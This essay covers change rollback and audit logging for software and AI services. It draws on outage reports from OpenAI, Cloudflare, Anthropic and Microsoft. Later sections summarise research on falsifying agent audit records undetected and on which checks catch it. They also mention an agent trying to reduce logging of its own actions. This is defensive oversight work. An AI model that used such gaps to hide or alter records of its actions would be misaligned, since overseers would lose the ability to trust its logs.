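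To improve reliability, OpenAI deployed a new telemetry service that collected detailed metrics about the control planes. Its configuration made every server in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and the work required for each request grew with the size of the cluster. If that work is proportional to the number of servers *n*, the total load grows with *n*². A cluster of 2,000 servers would then put 400 times as much load on its control plane as a test cluster of 100. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem.

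| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | An engineer's change merges, and the deployment starts |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers see the first minor effects; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers start moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers is at its worst |
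| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 5:36 and 5:45 pm | The API and then ChatGPT have largely recovered |
| 7:01 pm | ChatGPT and the video service Sora have fully recovered |
| 7:38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

DNS caching hid the damage at first. Servers could still reach each other using cached addresses after the control planes had failed, until those entries expired over the next 20 minutes. By then the rollout was nearly finished. Once the caches were empty, the servers all requested addresses again, which added to the load on the control planes.

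Diagnosis took about three minutes from the first alert. Recovery took another four hours and 22 minutes because engineers had to remove the telemetry service, and they could only do so through the API servers it had overloaded. To regain control, they simultaneously shrank clusters to reduce the load, blocked network access to the administrative APIs to stop new expensive requests, and added capacity to the API servers. Together, these steps gave them enough control to delete the service, cluster by cluster. Some clusters then stayed slow because so many programs were downloading what they needed to restart.

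Before the rollout, engineers checked how much processor time and memory the new service would use, but not the load it would put on the API servers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a post on a blog about software failures, notes that tests can show every program working correctly and still miss a fault that appears only at full load. It adds that spreading a change over time can make the cause harder to identify, because the effects are spread out too. OpenAI's engineers identified the cause almost at once, so this did not delay them, but the cache hid the damage at first and made the gradual rollout ineffective as a safety measure. The pause between stages has to be longer than the longest delay before damage shows. The caches lasted 20 minutes, so a rollout to hundreds of clusters in 29 minutes left no time to learn from the early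 ones.

### Keeping the way back separate

As the outage showed, a rollback must not depend on anything the change can break. An approver can check this by listing the systems the rollback needs, such as the network, the login service and the toggle store, and the systems the change could overload or stop. If any system is on both lists, the team needs to find another way to roll back before making the change.

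The second list is harder to write, and OpenAI's engineers would probably have left the API servers off it. It is safer to include every shared system the change sends traffic to, even if no one expects the traffic to be heavy.

For an ordinary toggle, the lease already provides a separate way to roll back, because each server holds the end time and can return to the baseline without receiving a command. A lease would have helped OpenAI only if the telemetry service itself had a built-in time limit, because the fault came from a newly installed program rather than a value that existing programs looked up.

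In December 2024, OpenAI promised emergency access to its Kubernetes API servers "in any circumstances". On the night of 9 June 2025, according to the company, a routine operating system update removed the network routes from many of its GPU servers. Error rates in ChatGPT reached about 35%, and engineers did not fully restore the service until 3 pm the next day. OpenAI wrote that the lack of an emergency "break-glass" tool to reconnect the servers had prolonged the recovery. It had not broken its December promise, which concerned Kubernetes, but emergency access to one system does not cover every way engineers can lose access.

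Recovery can be quick when engineers still have the access they need to roll back a change. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) reports that on 24 June 2025 a wrong routing rule sent requests to the wrong service, and engineers removed it after 13 minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reversed a setting that had crowded ChatGPT's web traffic onto too few servers, and service returned about 40 minutes after the trouble began. These faults were also simpler, so access alone does not explain the faster recovery.

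Security controls can prevent a rollback as effectively as an overload can. Cloudflare's customer login page used Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots. When Turnstile failed in November 2025, customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings, and Cloudflare's staff could not reach some of the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people practised using them.

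An emergency route that bypasses the normal login checks is also attractive to attackers. The company can limit the route to a few actions, such as restoring a saved baseline, and keep the audit log of its use outside the failing system. If staff don't practice using the route, it may not work when they need it.

### Several changes at once

OpenAI had one suspect. When several changes are live, engineers first have to find out which one to reverse, as Anthropic did in spring 2026 after users complained that its coding agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

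| Change | Live from | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, so that the model thought for less time | 4 March | 7 April | Reverted |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forward fix |
| Length limits on replies, added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Reverted |

All three involved settings or product code around an unchanged model. None was a telemetry toggle, but a debug change can get lost among other changes in the same way.

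The second change was meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session. Instead, a bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn after that, so the model progressively lost its record of why it had done things. The bug also made requests miss a cache that normally reduces the processing they need. Anthropic thinks this explains seemingly unrelated complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

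Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it could not tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its standard evaluations reproduced the faults. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm that bug. It caught the length limits only when it removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

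Only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days. During that time, some users had lower reasoning effort, some had forgetful sessions, and others had both or neither. When Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, anyone with a forgetful session could reasonably have concluded that the reversal had failed. The third change arrived six days after the second ended, so complaints could continue almost without interruption.

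Anthropic explained the first change to users in a dialog inside the product, but its account mentions no such notice for the other two. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who asked the company to at least tell users when the system prompt changes.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed them. The evidence is weak because the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", are not the length limits Anthropic published, and may belong to another instruction that Anthropic never said it would remove. Comparing the live prompt with its baseline line by line would quickly settle such a dispute.

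A list of live changes with their start times and scopes lets investigators match complaints to causes. If the harm is serious, the team should revert every recent change that it safely can, then find the harmful one by restoring them one at a time on a small scope. This interrupts some harmless work. The alternative is to switch off half of the possible causes at a time. This finds one bad change among eight in three rounds, but it can mislead when there are two, because if each half contains one, the symptoms persist whichever half is off.

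### A workaround that hid another fault

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a problem caused by removing old code. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and picks from the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token on Google's TPU chips, and engineers added a workaround.

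This happened because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed this and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a separate, fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results.

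Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4, where it had been unable to reproduce the fault. A workaround that has run for eight months is part of the working state, whatever its author intended. Removing a workaround or an old toggle should therefore have the same small scope, stated measures and saved baseline as adding one.

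The fault also changed with things that should have been irrelevant, including which operations ran before it and "whether debugging tools were enabled". An engineer could turn on debugging, see correct output, and conclude that the problem had gone. Engineers should therefore run the final check on a repair after every debug toggle has returned to its baseline, and record in the investigation notes which toggles were on for each test.

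### When "off" is the untested position

Switching something off can cause failures, though people tend to assume it is safe. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare switched off an internal testing tool, and websites that account for about 28% of the web traffic it handles began returning errors.

Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Its firewall inspects the contents of requests for attacks, and engineers were gradually increasing the amount it could hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Their tool for testing new firewall rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so engineers turned it off. They made this second change through a system that reaches every server within seconds.

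The tool used a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules. Cloudflare's engineers followed the written procedure and disabled the rule with a killswitch that had worked well in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on an "execute" rule. The program correctly skipped the rule, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it look for the results the rule would have produced. It found none and stopped with an error.

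Errors began at 08:47 UTC, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. At 09:11 engineers reverted the change by turning the testing tool back on, and a minute later all traffic was normal. Engineers had identified the problem soon after making the change, but Cloudflare says that, as in November, security systems kept staff from tools they needed and slowed the repair. The revert spread as fast as the fault had because the system that distributes settings was still working.

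Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends killswitches because engineers facing an unexpected problem are better off with more ways to alter a running system, but it notes that each one adds complexity and so new ways to fail. The sensible response is to use killswitches regularly. `record_arguments` is normally off, so that state has had months of testing in ordinary service, but the safeguard classifier is normally on, and the code that runs without it may never have handled a real request. Before an engineer relies on a bypass in an emergency, the team should have tried it in a test system, turning the safeguard off and on again with each type of request that the live service receives.

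Engineers also need to decide in advance what a program does when a setting is missing or unreadable. Cloudflare's programs now keep the last configuration that worked, where they can. If none is available, they either let traffic through without the function or refuse it, whichever Cloudflare's engineers judged less harmful. For a filter that detects bots, Cloudflare prefers to let traffic through. A company whose classifier guards against an AI system helping with weapons has good reason to refuse requests instead.

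### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring a setting stops further harm but does not undo what the change has already done. On 20 February 2026, a new clean-up task at Cloudflare was supposed to remove the internet addresses of departing customers, but a bug in its query gave it a list of all customers' addresses, and it started deleting them (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The task had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses by the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, and restoring them took more than four additional hours. Some customers could switch their addresses back on themselves, but for around 300 blocks the task had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to send those settings to every server again.

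Cloudflare could rebuild this state because the information still existed. The company now plans to keep snapshots that engineers can restore almost immediately. Debug and telemetry changes can have effects that restoring a snapshot cannot reverse.

#### Data already captured

Turning off `record_arguments` leaves the captured arguments in the log store. Copies may also be in backups, a search index, an outside monitoring company's systems, a spreadsheet on an engineer's laptop or a screenshot in the incident ticket. The clean-up starts with a list of these places. NIST's control CM-12, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, requires an organisation to document where chosen kinds of information are stored, who has access and when the location changes. A team that kept such a record during the change can work through it instead of having to search for copies.

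After legal staff confirm that no court order covers the data, the team deletes each copy and then searches every store for a value it knows was captured, such as booking number 88213. Operators often cannot remove a single record from a backup, so the team can let backups expire on schedule and keep a list of deletions to repeat if anyone restores one. Customers may also ask about such copies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, chose the right to have data erased for its 2025 enforcement programme and describes it in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) as one of the rights people use most.

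Deleting captured text does not undo its exposure to anyone who has already read it. If the text included a password or access key, the owner of that credential has to replace it, and the log store's access records will show who could have seen it in the meantime.

#### Data already used

Training a model on captured debug text is harder to reverse than copying the text. Anthropic says in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that if consumers turn off the use of their chats for training, it will leave those chats out of future training runs. The chats remain in runs that have already started and in models already trained. An operator can likewise remove debug text from a training set and record which models were trained on it. Reliably removing it from a model means training again without it, which few operators will do for a handful of bookings. It is much easier to keep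 the debug store out of reach of any program that collects training data.

Rollback also doesn't undo what the system did while the change was active. If a bypassed classifier let a dangerous answer through, the user still has it. The company can scan the stored text afterwards, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts, and suspend accounts that exploited the bypass. If the assistant moved a flight by mistake, staff have to move it back and keep the audit records of both moves.

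#### Records never written

Between November 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI failed to write some of the audit records that business customers use to see who changed what in their accounts. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had split one large service into smaller ones, and that one of these lacked a setting it needed to publish audit events. A customer reported the gap. Engineers corrected the setting a little over two hours after opening an incident, but the correction did not restore the records missing from the preceding months.

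OpenAI then tried to reconstruct the missing records from other data. Microsoft's Azure, which hosted the database, had no detailed history of changes to it, and OpenAI's own copies of that history were incomplete. OpenAI could restore the fact that someone had created an access key or added a user, but not the "actor" field, which records who or what key made the change and details such as the network address. For settings that customers had changed several times, OpenAI could recover only the latest change. A customer investigating a suspicious key might therefore learn that it was created in January, but not who created it. OpenAI advised customers to consult their own identity and change records.

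After discovering such a gap, the team should first suspend the deletion of neighbouring records that could help with reconstruction, since they may be deleted soon. If the gateway keeps its login records for 30 days and the team discovers a three-month gap, about two-thirds of the useful ones are already gone. The team should then record when the gap began and ended and which events it affects, label every reconstructed record as such, and tell the people who depend on the log. Without the labels, an auditor could mistake an inference for a record made at the time.

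## Audit: showing what was changed and noticing what is missing

OpenAI learned from a customer, months after the gap began, that some of its audit records were missing. To avoid this, an operator has to record every change to a toggle, so that an investigator can tell what the system was recording at any time and who decided that. It also has to notice when expected records stop arriving, because a software fault or an attacker can stop them without anyone using the toggle tool.

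### The change record

Lindqvist's request for account 5820 describes what Lindqvist intended, while a change record has to describe what happened. Suppose Lindqvist identified the rejected argument on Tuesday afternoon and ended the lease early. The finished record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who or what acted | J. Lindqvist, through a login that the toggle tool verified; no agent involved |
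| Setting | `record_arguments`, for failed `change_booking` calls only |
| Old and new value | Off; on |
| Scope | Account 5820, on all 40 production servers |
| Reason | Find out which argument the booking system rejects |
| Approval | T. Moreau, Tuesday 10:00 |
| Expiry | Wednesday 10:00 |
| Actual end | Tuesday 15:20, by J. Lindqvist |
| Verification | Tuesday 19:05: all 40 servers report "off", and the latest failed call has no arguments on its span |

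The last two fields are recorded hours after the others. The toggle tool should add them as new entries that point to the original entry, because if people can complete old entries, they can also alter them. A search for changes without an end entry then lists every change that is still open.

The engineer should supply only the reason for the change. The tool can take the account, values and times from its own data, which leaves less room for error. It should also record the requests it refuses, such as an agent's attempts to reduce logging of its own actions.

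Whoever makes a change must not be able to edit the record of it. NIST's control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. Audit information includes audit log settings, so the control also covers a toggle that determines what an audit log contains. Stronger versions of the control require storing records on a physically separate system, so that an attacker who takes over the audited system does not get its records too. Another version, listed by Open Security Architecture, requires two people to authorise moving or deleting audit information. At the travel company, the toggle tool could send its entries to a store that the security team runs, where the tool can add entries but not change them.

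In August 2025, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building AI agents, did not reliably record changes to agents' settings. According to Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), someone with editing rights could switch off an agent's conversation logging without producing the audit event that Microsoft had documented. Removing the agent's login requirement and publishing the new version produced no event either. An attacker could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation logging and extracted internal data, leaving the security team no record of the changes or the conversations. Datadog describes this as a possible attack and does not report that anyone carried it out.

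### Whether a ten-minute limit makes the record unnecessary

Instana, an IBM monitoring product, runs a small program called an agent (not an AI agent) on each server. In October 2025, a customer asked IBM to make Instana record an audit entry whenever someone switches the agent's log level from Info to Debug (IBM, *Would like logging in audit log for when an agent is changed*, 2025).

A product manager replied in January 2026 that a log-level change made from Instana's dashboard reverts after ten minutes, and asked why the customer wanted to know who had made it. The customer answered that the level had previously failed to revert and that the logs had filled a hard drive. IBM said this would be a bug and asked for a support ticket. It then closed the request because the change is temporary and a default installation keeps at most 50 megabytes of these logs. It invited the customer to reopen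 the request if that was not enough.

IBM's position is partly reasonable, because a change that ends quickly and stores little does little harm, and filling an audit log with routine entries makes serious ones harder to find. The size limit should also protect the disk if the timer fails, although neither side explained how logs capped at 50 megabytes could have filled the disk.

The customer wanted the record because the timer had failed. Unless the start of each change is recorded, nobody has a list of changes that should have ended. Even a working timer does not show who turned the setting on, or stop that person from turning it on again every ten minutes. Ten minutes is also long enough for a debug message to copy a password into a log. The record takes up almost no space. At one kilobyte per entry, a thousand switches a year take up one megabyte, a fiftieth of the debug log that IBM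 is willing to keep on every server.

A short expiry is a good reason to drop the approver and the written explanation, as in the pre-approved tier. The tool can still automatically log the account, values, scope and times, and leave that entry out of the list staff look at every day.

### What a hash chain proves

Even when a store only accepts new entries, people have to trust whoever runs it not to alter the log. A hash chain lets them check whether anyone has. Each entry *e*ᵢ contains *H*(*e*ᵢ₋₁), a hash of the full text of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

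| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday 10:00: `record_arguments` on for account 5820 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Tuesday 15:20: `record_arguments` off | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Tuesday 19:05: all 40 servers checked | 7e09 | c3d8 |

If someone later changes the account number in entry 1, the entry's hash becomes, say, 52bf, but entry 2 still contains a41c, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 contains 7e09 and no remaining entry has that hash.

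No entry follows entry 3, so altering it doesn't break the chain. Someone who controls the whole log can also rewrite entry 1 and recompute every later hash. The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to a place outside that person's control. If the security team holds c3d8, it will notice that a rewritten chain ends in a different hash.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much each of these layers adds. They built a recorder for AI agents and tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions.

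| Attack | Hash chain alone | With every 100 events sealed under one combined hash | With the combined hashes also published on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log for different readers | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed one position in ten, the last entry. Only publishing the hashes exposed the two versions, because each was internally consistent. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, a negligible difference when a tool call takes 0.4 seconds. Publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when organisations in dispute have not agreed on a third party to trust. For a company's internal audits, they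 think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough.

The researchers also planted failures in a log and searched for them. A text search for safety checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the recorder's structured fields returned only the correct match. Because the researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, investigators of real incidents should expect a smaller advantage.

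If the software never writes an event, none of these designs will show that it is missing. If a bug made the toggle tool skip the entry whenever an agent changed a setting, the three entries above would still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not aim for completeness. It protects the events that reach it, but someone can suppress an event before it reaches the recorder without breaking the chain. The recorder also cannot guarantee that entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine are true.

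### Records that only the agent software writes

The software that runs an agent usually also writes the record of what the agent did. If that software leaves something out, protecting the log from tampering won't reveal the omission. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. Three kept append-only logs, but the same software wrote those logs.

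They then made one coding tool, aider, write false records and protect them with a hash chain. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, the software rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, these rejections left 19 records incomplete, with no sign that anything was missing. Of all 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

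Careful reading was also an unreliable check. Three models read the records and identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but did much worse when asked whether someone had altered a record.

| Reader | Altered records that the reader called altered | Unaltered records that the reader called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
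| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues refined their alterations until a strong model could not pick them out in a side-by-side comparison, so the rates apply to careful tampering. Clumsy edits would probably be easier to spot.

A second, independent record worked much better. The researchers placed one logging program between the agent software and the model, and used another to record every process the software started and every file it changed. The agent software could not write to this second record. A program then compared the two records, counting anything only in the second as an omission and anything only in the agent's own as an invention or an alteration. On runs where the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. On 84 clean records, it raised no false alarms about invented content. It flagged omissions on 15 of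 them, all real calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

The comparison did less well in an earlier test. It found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions named beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The number of clean records flagged fell to one after the researchers extended the exemptions, partly based on what they had read. Operators who introduce such a comparison should therefore expect false alarms at first.

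The method also assumes that the company running the system is honest, since it could rewrite the second record. Dai and colleagues checked their second record against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched. A company with zero data retention could not make this check. The experiments covered five tools and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they do not show how well the comparison works on an agent that runs for days.

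The travel company's booking system is already close to a second writer, because it keeps its own list of changed bookings. The agent software cannot edit that list, so comparing it with the assistant's audit records would expose changes missing from the records and recorded changes that never happened.

### Microsoft's missing security logs

In September 2024, a repair to Microsoft's logging system caused the company to lose security logs that customers use to detect intruders. This happened in ordinary cloud services, but AI systems send their records through the same kind of pipeline.

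Microsoft had changed its log collection service to remove a limit, which triggered a fault in the monitoring program that collects and uploads each server's logs. If the service sent the program several commands in quick succession to switch to a new upload address during an upload, parts of the program waited for one another forever. In its review, which Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes at length, Microsoft calls this a deadlock.

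The program kept collecting logs and saving them in a cache on the server's disk, and it uploaded the cached logs when it was restarted. But when a cache filled up before a restart, the program overwrote the oldest records, and nobody can recover them.

| Service | What customers may have lost |
|---|---|
| Entra, which handles logins | Sign-in and activity logs, including the copies that go to Microsoft's security products |
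| Sentinel, which detects attacks | Security events and alerts |
| Azure Monitor | Query results, and alerts that depend on them |
| Trusted Signing | Signing logs, which also led Microsoft to bill too little |
| Logic Apps, Healthcare APIs and Virtual Desktop | Some diagnostic and platform logs |
| Power Platform | Small amounts of data in various reports |

The fault began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September. *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*, from Help Net Security, reports that two weeks later engineers introduced a partly effective workaround, periodically restarting the program or the server. Most of the gaps ended on 19 September, but some services had problems until 3 October. Microsoft eventually rolled back a service change, a company vice president told Cybersecurity Dive.

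Because of the cache, the size of the loss depended on how quickly engineers restarted the program. If a server's cache held four days of records, a restart on 5 September would have saved everything, while a first restart on 19 September would have lost about 12 days. Detecting the fault within three days was therefore of limited use without a quick way to act on it.

Microsoft said it had followed its safe deployment practices but still missed the problem. Those practices may have relied on signs of trouble that this fault did not produce, since the services stayed up. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that the company planned to monitor the health of the logging program and close gaps in its end-to-end tests.

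Microsoft also said it had told every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing. The way Microsoft delivered notices may partly explain this. *Partially incomplete log data due to monitoring agent issue* (cloudscout.one, 2024) shows that only a customer's global administrator or a designated privacy reader could open the update announcing the final review. An operator that loses records should notify the people who investigate incidents as well as those who administer accounts.

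### Noticing silence

An alert usually fires when something appears in a log, such as ten failed logins in a minute. If the log stops, the alert stops too, and the failure looks the same as a period without incidents. Operators need checks that raise an alarm when records are missing, and these should run outside the logging pipeline so that they don't fail with it.

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a small record that every server sends once a minute. If three in a row fail to reach the final store, someone gets an alert. The heartbeat has to take the same route as the audit records. In Microsoft's case, only the uploading part of the program had stopped, so a separate signal that the program was running would have looked normal throughout.

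A heartbeat proves that the route is open, but not that the system writes each kind of record. To check this, the operator can plant test events. For example, a test account fails to log in, a test customer changes a booking, and a program then searches the final store for the expected records. Datadog found the Copilot Studio gap in a similar way, by creating an agent, changing its settings, waiting 24 hours and searching for the events that Microsoft had documented.

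Such tests have to continue after a repair. In October 2025, Datadog confirmed that all four missing event types had returned. By November, two had disappeared again, including the one for switching off conversation logging. One of those two later appeared intermittently. In March 2026, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem.

Planted events reveal large losses quickly but often miss small ones. If the system loses a share *f* of its records at random, the chance that at least one of *m* planted events goes missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. With one planted event every ten minutes, or 144 a day, the chance of detecting a loss within a day is more than 99.9% if the system loses 5% of its records, but only 13% if it loses 0.1%.

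Sequence numbers can reveal the loss of a single record. Each server numbers its audit records as it creates them, before they enter any queue. If the store holds numbers 8101, 8102 and 8104 from server 31, it is missing 8103. If the latest record is lost, there is no visible gap until a later one arrives. The heartbeat can reveal this loss by including the latest number the server has issued. An action that never gets a number leaves no gap at all, so the operator also needs a count of actions from another source.

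### Comparing requests with records

Suppose customers change 500,000 bookings a day through the assistant, spread evenly over 40 servers and 24 hours. The booking system counts the changes itself and notes which server requested each one. At 18:00, server 31 stops uploading its audit records. The next morning, the company compares the two counts:

| Comparison | Changes in the booking system | Audit records | Missing |
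|---|---|---|---|
| All servers, whole day | 500,000 | 496,875 | 0.6% |
| Server 31, whole day | 12,500 | 9,375 | 25% |
| Server 31, 18:00 to 19:00 | 521 | 0 | 100% |

Someone watching only the total number of audit records would see nothing unusual, because the number of bookings varies by more than 0.6% from day to day. Comparing the total with the booking system's count removes that uncertainty. Breaking the comparison down by server and hour also reveals the fault sooner. An hourly check would have found it shortly after 19:00, before server 31 had lost anything from its local queue.

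Some records arrive late, so the check should allow, say, 15 minutes before it treats one as missing. Totals can also agree when there is a fault, for example if the system loses ten records and writes ten others twice. Matching the identifiers of individual changes avoids this. If a change is in the booking system but not in the audit store, its audit record is missing. If it is in the audit store but not in the booking system, the record describes a change that never took place.

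Even when no records are missing, some may have empty fields. Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024) quotes a Microsoft notice about login records that, for some attempts, did not show the final error result. A configuration change caused the problem, which lasted from 19 June to 29 July 2024. The comparison should therefore also count records with an empty required field.

The same method works for safeguard classifiers if the system records a verdict for every exchange, including harmless ones. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, a daily comparison would then have shown about 400,000 exchanges and no verdicts.

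When a check finds a shortfall, investigators can search the change records for a possible cause, such as a toggle that someone changed on server 31 shortly before 18:00. For diagnostic signals, the check must also take leases into account, so that an approved cut in sampling does not set off an alarm. No lease can reduce audit records, so any shortfall in them is a fault or an attack.

### Delivery that does not drop records silently

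Many logging programs discard records when a queue fills up, because they put the speed of the service first. That is acceptable for diagnostic signals. Audit records need durable delivery, in which the system keeps each record until the final store has confirmed that it holds it:

1. The server writes an entry to its own disk before it calls `change_booking`, and a second one with the outcome afterwards. A crash between the two leaves a visible unfinished entry.
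2. The server sends both entries to the store and keeps its copies until the store confirms that it has saved them.
3. If no confirmation arrives, the server sends them again. The store recognises repeats by their identifiers and keeps one copy.
4. The server alerts staff when its queue is half full.
5. If the queue fills up completely, the server stops accepting actions that require an audit record.

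Audit records take little disk space. At 4 kilobytes per changed booking, a server that handles 12,500 changes a day needs 50 megabytes a day, so one gigabyte lasts 20 days. A buffer in memory is not a substitute for records on disk. rsyslog's *Message Ringbuffer Action* describes one that overwrites its oldest messages when full and loses everything on a restart, and warns that it does not replace audit retention or a disk queue.

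Operators also have to test their safety mechanisms under a realistic load. On 14 November 2024, a bug gave Cloudflare's log-forwarding program a blank configuration, which implied that no customer wanted any logs. Engineers reversed the change in under five minutes, according to Cloudflare (2024). But the program had an old safety mechanism that forwarded logs for every customer whenever its configuration was missing. The next system in the pipeline had to create about 40 times its usual number of buffers, and the overload left it needing a full restart. Nobody had configured its protection against this kind of overload. Over about three and a half hours, Cloudflare lost 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers. A ten-minute expiry, like the one on Instana's debug level, would not have prevented the loss, because engineers had already removed the faulty setting by then.

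NIST's basic AU-5 control requires an alert when audit logging fails, but the organisation chooses who receives it, how soon, and what else to do. NIST's examples of further actions include shutting the system down and overwriting the oldest records, which is what Microsoft's program did. The organisation may also decide to do nothing beyond the alert. An operator can therefore comply with AU-5 and still lose evidence.

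The control's optional additions are stricter. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows that two of them, a warning when storage is filling up and real-time alerts for chosen failures, are in NIST's baseline for high-impact systems. Three others are in no baseline: rejecting network traffic that the audit log has no room for, shutting down fully or partly when logging fails, and providing a backup way to log. The fifth step of the procedure above is a partial shutdown, since the assistant could still answer questions about luggage while refusing to change flights.

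HashiCorp's Vault is a program that stores passwords and access keys. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, it does not respond to requests when none of its enabled audit logs can record them, because ignoring such failures would give attackers an opening. However, HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that a network outage between Vault and its audit log can make Vault stop responding, and every program that needs a password from it then has to wait.

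A system that refuses to run without a log still needs a check that the records exist. In *Vault file audit log availability behaviour*, a user on HashiCorp's forum describes deleting Vault's audit file while the program was running. Vault kept serving requests, and after a restart it created a new, empty file. Vault probably still had the deleted file open, so its writes succeeded even though nobody could read them. Logging a test event and then searching for it would have revealed the problem within minutes.

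### The periodic review

Automatic checks look at one change or one hour at a time. Some problems are visible only across many changes, so someone has to review the change records at regular intervals. NIST's control AU-6 requires organisations to review audit records at a frequency they choose, report what they find, and adjust the amount of review when the risk changes. For toggles, a program can prepare the following list every week, and a person who neither requests nor approves changes can go through it every month:

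| What to look for | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Toggles past their expiry | Change records whose expiry has passed without a verified end | Restore the baseline, find out why the lease failed, and delete any data captured after the deadline |
| Repeated renewals | Total time for each setting and scope, whoever made the requests | End the change or propose it as a new baseline |
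| Break-glass use | Emergency changes by team and setting, including any that nobody reviewed afterwards | Complete the missing reviews and look for a cause that several emergencies share |
| Mismatches with the baseline | Live values that neither the baseline nor a lease explains | Find the change record; if there is none, treat the mismatch as a possible attack until someone explains it |

A mismatch without a change record deserves the most attention. Either someone changed the setting outside the toggle tool, or the tool failed to write the record. In both cases, the company cannot rely on its change history.

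Renewals often point to a gap in the baseline rather than misconduct. Suppose a month's 43 changes include nine renewals, seven of them for `record_arguments`. The approvers had good reason to grant each one, but together they show that engineers regularly need to know which argument the booking system rejected. The team could add the name of the rejected field, without its value, to every failed span. Engineers would then need the toggle less often, and the company would store less customer data.

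The reviewer should also test the alarms by stopping the audit log on one test server to see whether anyone gets an alert and how long it takes.

### The cost of logs that few people read

Engineers may object that audit logs cost money every day and that hardly anyone opens them. Logs do often go unread, and an unread log does not stop an attack, just as the emails that Knight Capital's staff overlooked did not stop its losses.

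Ten toggle changes a week, with four one-kilobyte entries each, add up to about two megabytes a year, so the change history costs almost nothing to store. Records of every action an agent takes cost more, though still little if they leave out conversation text.

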